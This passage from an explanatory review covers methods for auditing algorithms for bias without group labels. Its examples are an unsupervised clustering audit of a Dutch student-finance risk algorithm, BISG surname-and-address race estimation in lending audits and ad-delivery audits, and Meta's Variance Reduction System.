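The tool needs a number for each person that measures the outcome of interest. Here it was 1 for students the algorithm rated high risk and 0 for the rest. The clustering then works as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one in which the outcome varies most.
3. Split it in two according to the students' education, age and distance from their parents.
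4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough and at least one has an average outcome no lower than the whole cluster's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no cluster can be split further.

A yes-or-no outcome varies most when half the members have it, so the tool would try to split a cluster with 50% high-risk students before one with 3%. It splits the cluster using k-modes, a version of K-means for categories, which ignores the outcome and assigns each student to whichever of two typical profiles they share more characteristics with. The two parts can't both have a lower average than the whole, so in practice the tool can reject a split only because of the size limit.

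The researchers formed the clusters from 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%, placing each new student in the cluster with the closest profile. They then compared the share of high-risk students inside and outside each cluster. Because they tested several clusters, they used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each one.

Without such precautions, the tool can report bias that doesn't exist. In simulations with no real difference between groups, the clusters still differed substantially on the data used to form them, but not on new data.

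### What the tool flagged

The main analysis covered 214,599 students from 2014. The last column is an estimate because the researchers had no data on individual students' origins. They had only the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance, which they averaged over each cluster.

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Rated high risk | Non-European migration background |
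|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Mostly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

All three clusters differed significantly from the rest of the students in the held-out data. This was almost inevitable, because the agency's scores depended mainly on the same three characteristics that the tool used to form the clusters. With this many students, even cluster 2's difference of two percentage points was highly significant.

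The stronger evidence is that the clusters with more high-risk students also had more students with a non-European background. The same happened in the 2019 data, where the tool found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 14% in the other.

The clusters are a poor substitute for group labels. The figures for 2014 imply that cluster 3 contained only about 35% of all students with a non-European background, and that most students in the cluster didn't have such a background. The gap between clusters is also a poor guide to the size of the gap between groups. If students of different origins in the same cluster were equally likely to be high risk, the overall rates would be about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for the others, a gap of 10 points compared with 47 between clusters 1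 and 3.

Without the official statistics, an auditor would have learned only that the algorithm scored vocational students who lived near their parents unfavorably, which anyone could have seen from the scoring rules. The tool would be more useful for a model whose rules nobody can read, but someone would still have to suspect that the flagged cluster was connected with origin.

Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, not as proof of discrimination. EU law can allow a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The audit also couldn't compare error rates between groups, because the agency knew the true living arrangements of only the 3,179 students it had investigated.

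### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Regulators have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to check American car-loan and credit-card lenders for discrimination without data on applicants' race. BISG estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Kallus and colleagues note that researchers have also used it widely to study health care.

BISG starts with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood and updates it with their surname:

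$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}, \text{address}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{address})\; P(\text{surname} \mid \text{race})$$

This assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group. The neighbourhood shares below come from Chen and colleagues and describe a census tract in Autauga County, Alabama. The surname frequencies are invented for this example.

| Group | Share of neighbourhood | People with this surname, per 1,000 | Product | Estimated probability |
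|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.86 | 1 | 0.860 | 51% |
| Black | 0.10 | 8 | 0.800 | 48% |
| Hispanic | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.3% |

The last column shows each product divided by the total of 1.675. The surname raises the probability that this person is Black from 10% to 48%. An auditor who assigns people to a group when their probability of belonging to it is above 50% would still count this person as white, and one who requires 80% would leave them out of the analysis.

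### Why the estimated gap can be too large or too small

Regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company. This was controversial, partly because studies had found that the method exaggerated racial gaps. To find out why, Chen and colleagues analysed about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' race. The public data don't include surnames, so they estimated race from location alone.

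Assigning people to groups with a threshold overstated the gap in approval rates between white and Black applicants. It estimated the rate for white applicants accurately but underestimated the rates for Black and Hispanic applicants. When the method uses only location, it can label people as Black only if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where Black applicants had lower approval rates than elsewhere.

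Suppose 30 of 100 Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and the lender approves 50% of them, compared with 75% of the other 70. The true approval rate for Black applicants is 67.5%, but a method that uses only the first 30 would estimate 50%.

A stricter threshold made the exaggeration worse. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63%. But Chen and colleagues warn that a low threshold isn't necessarily safe. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two opposing errors partly cancelled out, which might not happen with other data.

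Counting people as fractional members of each group avoids the threshold, but it made the gap in the mortgage data look too small. With $A$ as a person's group, $Y$ as the lender's decision and $Z$ as the location, the error in the estimated approval rate of group $u$ approaches

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(\mathbb{1}\{A=u\},\, Y \mid Z)]}{P(A=u)}$$

If the lender approves members of the group more often than their neighbours, the covariance is positive and the method underestimates the group's approval rate. For example, if the lender approves white applicants more often than their Black neighbours, the method underestimates the white rate and overestimates the Black rate, so it underestimates the gap.

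In the mortgage data, the true gap therefore lay between the two estimates, but an auditor can't count on this elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' earlier example of two neighbourhoods, both estimates were too large.

### Auditing who sees an advertisement

In audits of online advertising, wrong race labels can hide real bias. Auditors run two ads, such as one for hip-hop and one for music in general, at the same time for the same audience and compare who sees them. If the platform shows one ad to a smaller share of Black people than the other, its algorithm has skewed the delivery. This comparison rules out other explanations, such as who happened to be online.

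Auditors have usually built these audiences from voter lists, but only a few American states record voters' race. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) studies what happens if auditors infer race with BISG instead. It proves that, under its assumptions, wrong labels don't create a skew where none exists but always make a real one look smaller.

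In the paper's main example, an auditor targets 15,000 people inferred to be Black and 15,000 inferred to be white. Based on North Carolina voter records, about half of the people inferred to be Black aren't Black, and 14% of those inferred to be white are Black. The platform shows a neutral ad to 6.5% of people regardless of race. It shows a second ad 13% less often than that to Black people and 13% more often to everyone else.

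| Race labels | Black share, skewed ad | Black share, neutral ad | Measured skew | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 43.5% | 50.0% | 6.5 points | Yes |
| Inferred | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2.2 points | No |
| Inferred, with correction | 27.6% | 33.1% | 5.5 points | Yes |

The skewed ad reaches 976 of the people inferred to be Black, and the neutral ad reaches 975. The skewed ad reaches fewer of the Black people in this group but more of the people who aren't Black, and the two effects almost cancel out.

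The correction is possible even though platforms report only totals, not who saw each ad. Let $u$ be the number of people targeted in each inferred group, $e$ the share of the inferred Black group who aren't Black, and $f$ the share of the inferred white group who are. The numbers of people in the two groups who see the ad, $n_B$ and $n_W$, should then be

$$n_B = uR\,[S(1-e) + (2-S)\,e], \qquad n_W = uR\,[S f + (2-S)(1-f)]$$

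Here $R$ is the normal delivery rate and $S$ is the platform's preference, where 1 means no preference. These are the only unknowns, so the auditor can find them with two equations. In the example, $R = 0.065$ and $S = 0.87$, and the auditor can use these values to estimate that 544 Black people and 1,429 white people saw the ad. The corrected shares are lower because only a third of the supposedly balanced audience is Black.

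This is a best case, because the correction uses the exact error rates that produced the simulated data. A real auditor would have to estimate those rates, and the method doesn't account for the uncertainty in the estimates. Larger audiences also help. With 10,000 people, the uncorrected audit missed cases where the platform showed the ad to Black people 9–27% less often than normal, but with 150,000 it missed only cases between 1% and 6%.

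The effect is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found with thresholds because the labelling errors relate differently to the outcome. Imana and colleagues assume that the platform responds to people's true race, not the auditor's labels, so the errors shrink the measured difference between groups. In the mortgage data, whether the method could identify someone as Black depended on their neighbourhood, which was also linked to their chance of getting a loan.

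### Changing a system as well as auditing it

In the Dutch case, the researchers used the clusters only to detect bias, and did so after the agency had stopped using the algorithm. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists another use of the same tool, a review of a disinformation classifier trained on a Twitter dataset.

Meta has used inferred race to change how it delivers ads. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023 and for job and credit ads later that year. The system uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of the people who have seen an ad and adjusts further delivery accordingly.

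Meta's system reduces bias without asking users their race, but its designers chose the racial categories in advance, so it doesn't discover which groups need help. Imana and colleagues say it's unclear whether the system corrects for BISG's errors. If it doesn't, it might underestimate the skew it is meant to remove. Their proof of this underestimation covers pairs of ads, though, and Meta's system doesn't use pairs.

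Neither the Dutch audit nor Meta's system is a case of an unsupervised method finding unknown groups and then changing a deployed model. There may be unpublished cases, since organisations don't always have to publish their audits.

### What audits and benchmarks can each measure

An audit can show whether a particular system treats real people differently, and its findings can lead to compensation or a change in the system. A student-finance agency can't learn from a Waterbirds score whether its own rules are unfair. The Dutch audit also found practical problems that benchmarks usually leave out. For example, the algorithm couldn't score 34,050 students in 2014, in some cases because the agency didn't know how far they lived from their parents.

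Benchmarks provide the true group of every test example, so researchers can measure how much of a group a method misses. Researchers can also compare several methods on the same data and retrain the model to test a correction. The Dutch researchers tried one clustering method on a finished algorithm, so their results don't show whether another method would have found clusters closer to the real groups. Imana and colleagues simulated their ads because a real platform's true skew is unknown and testing many conditions with paid ads would cost too much.
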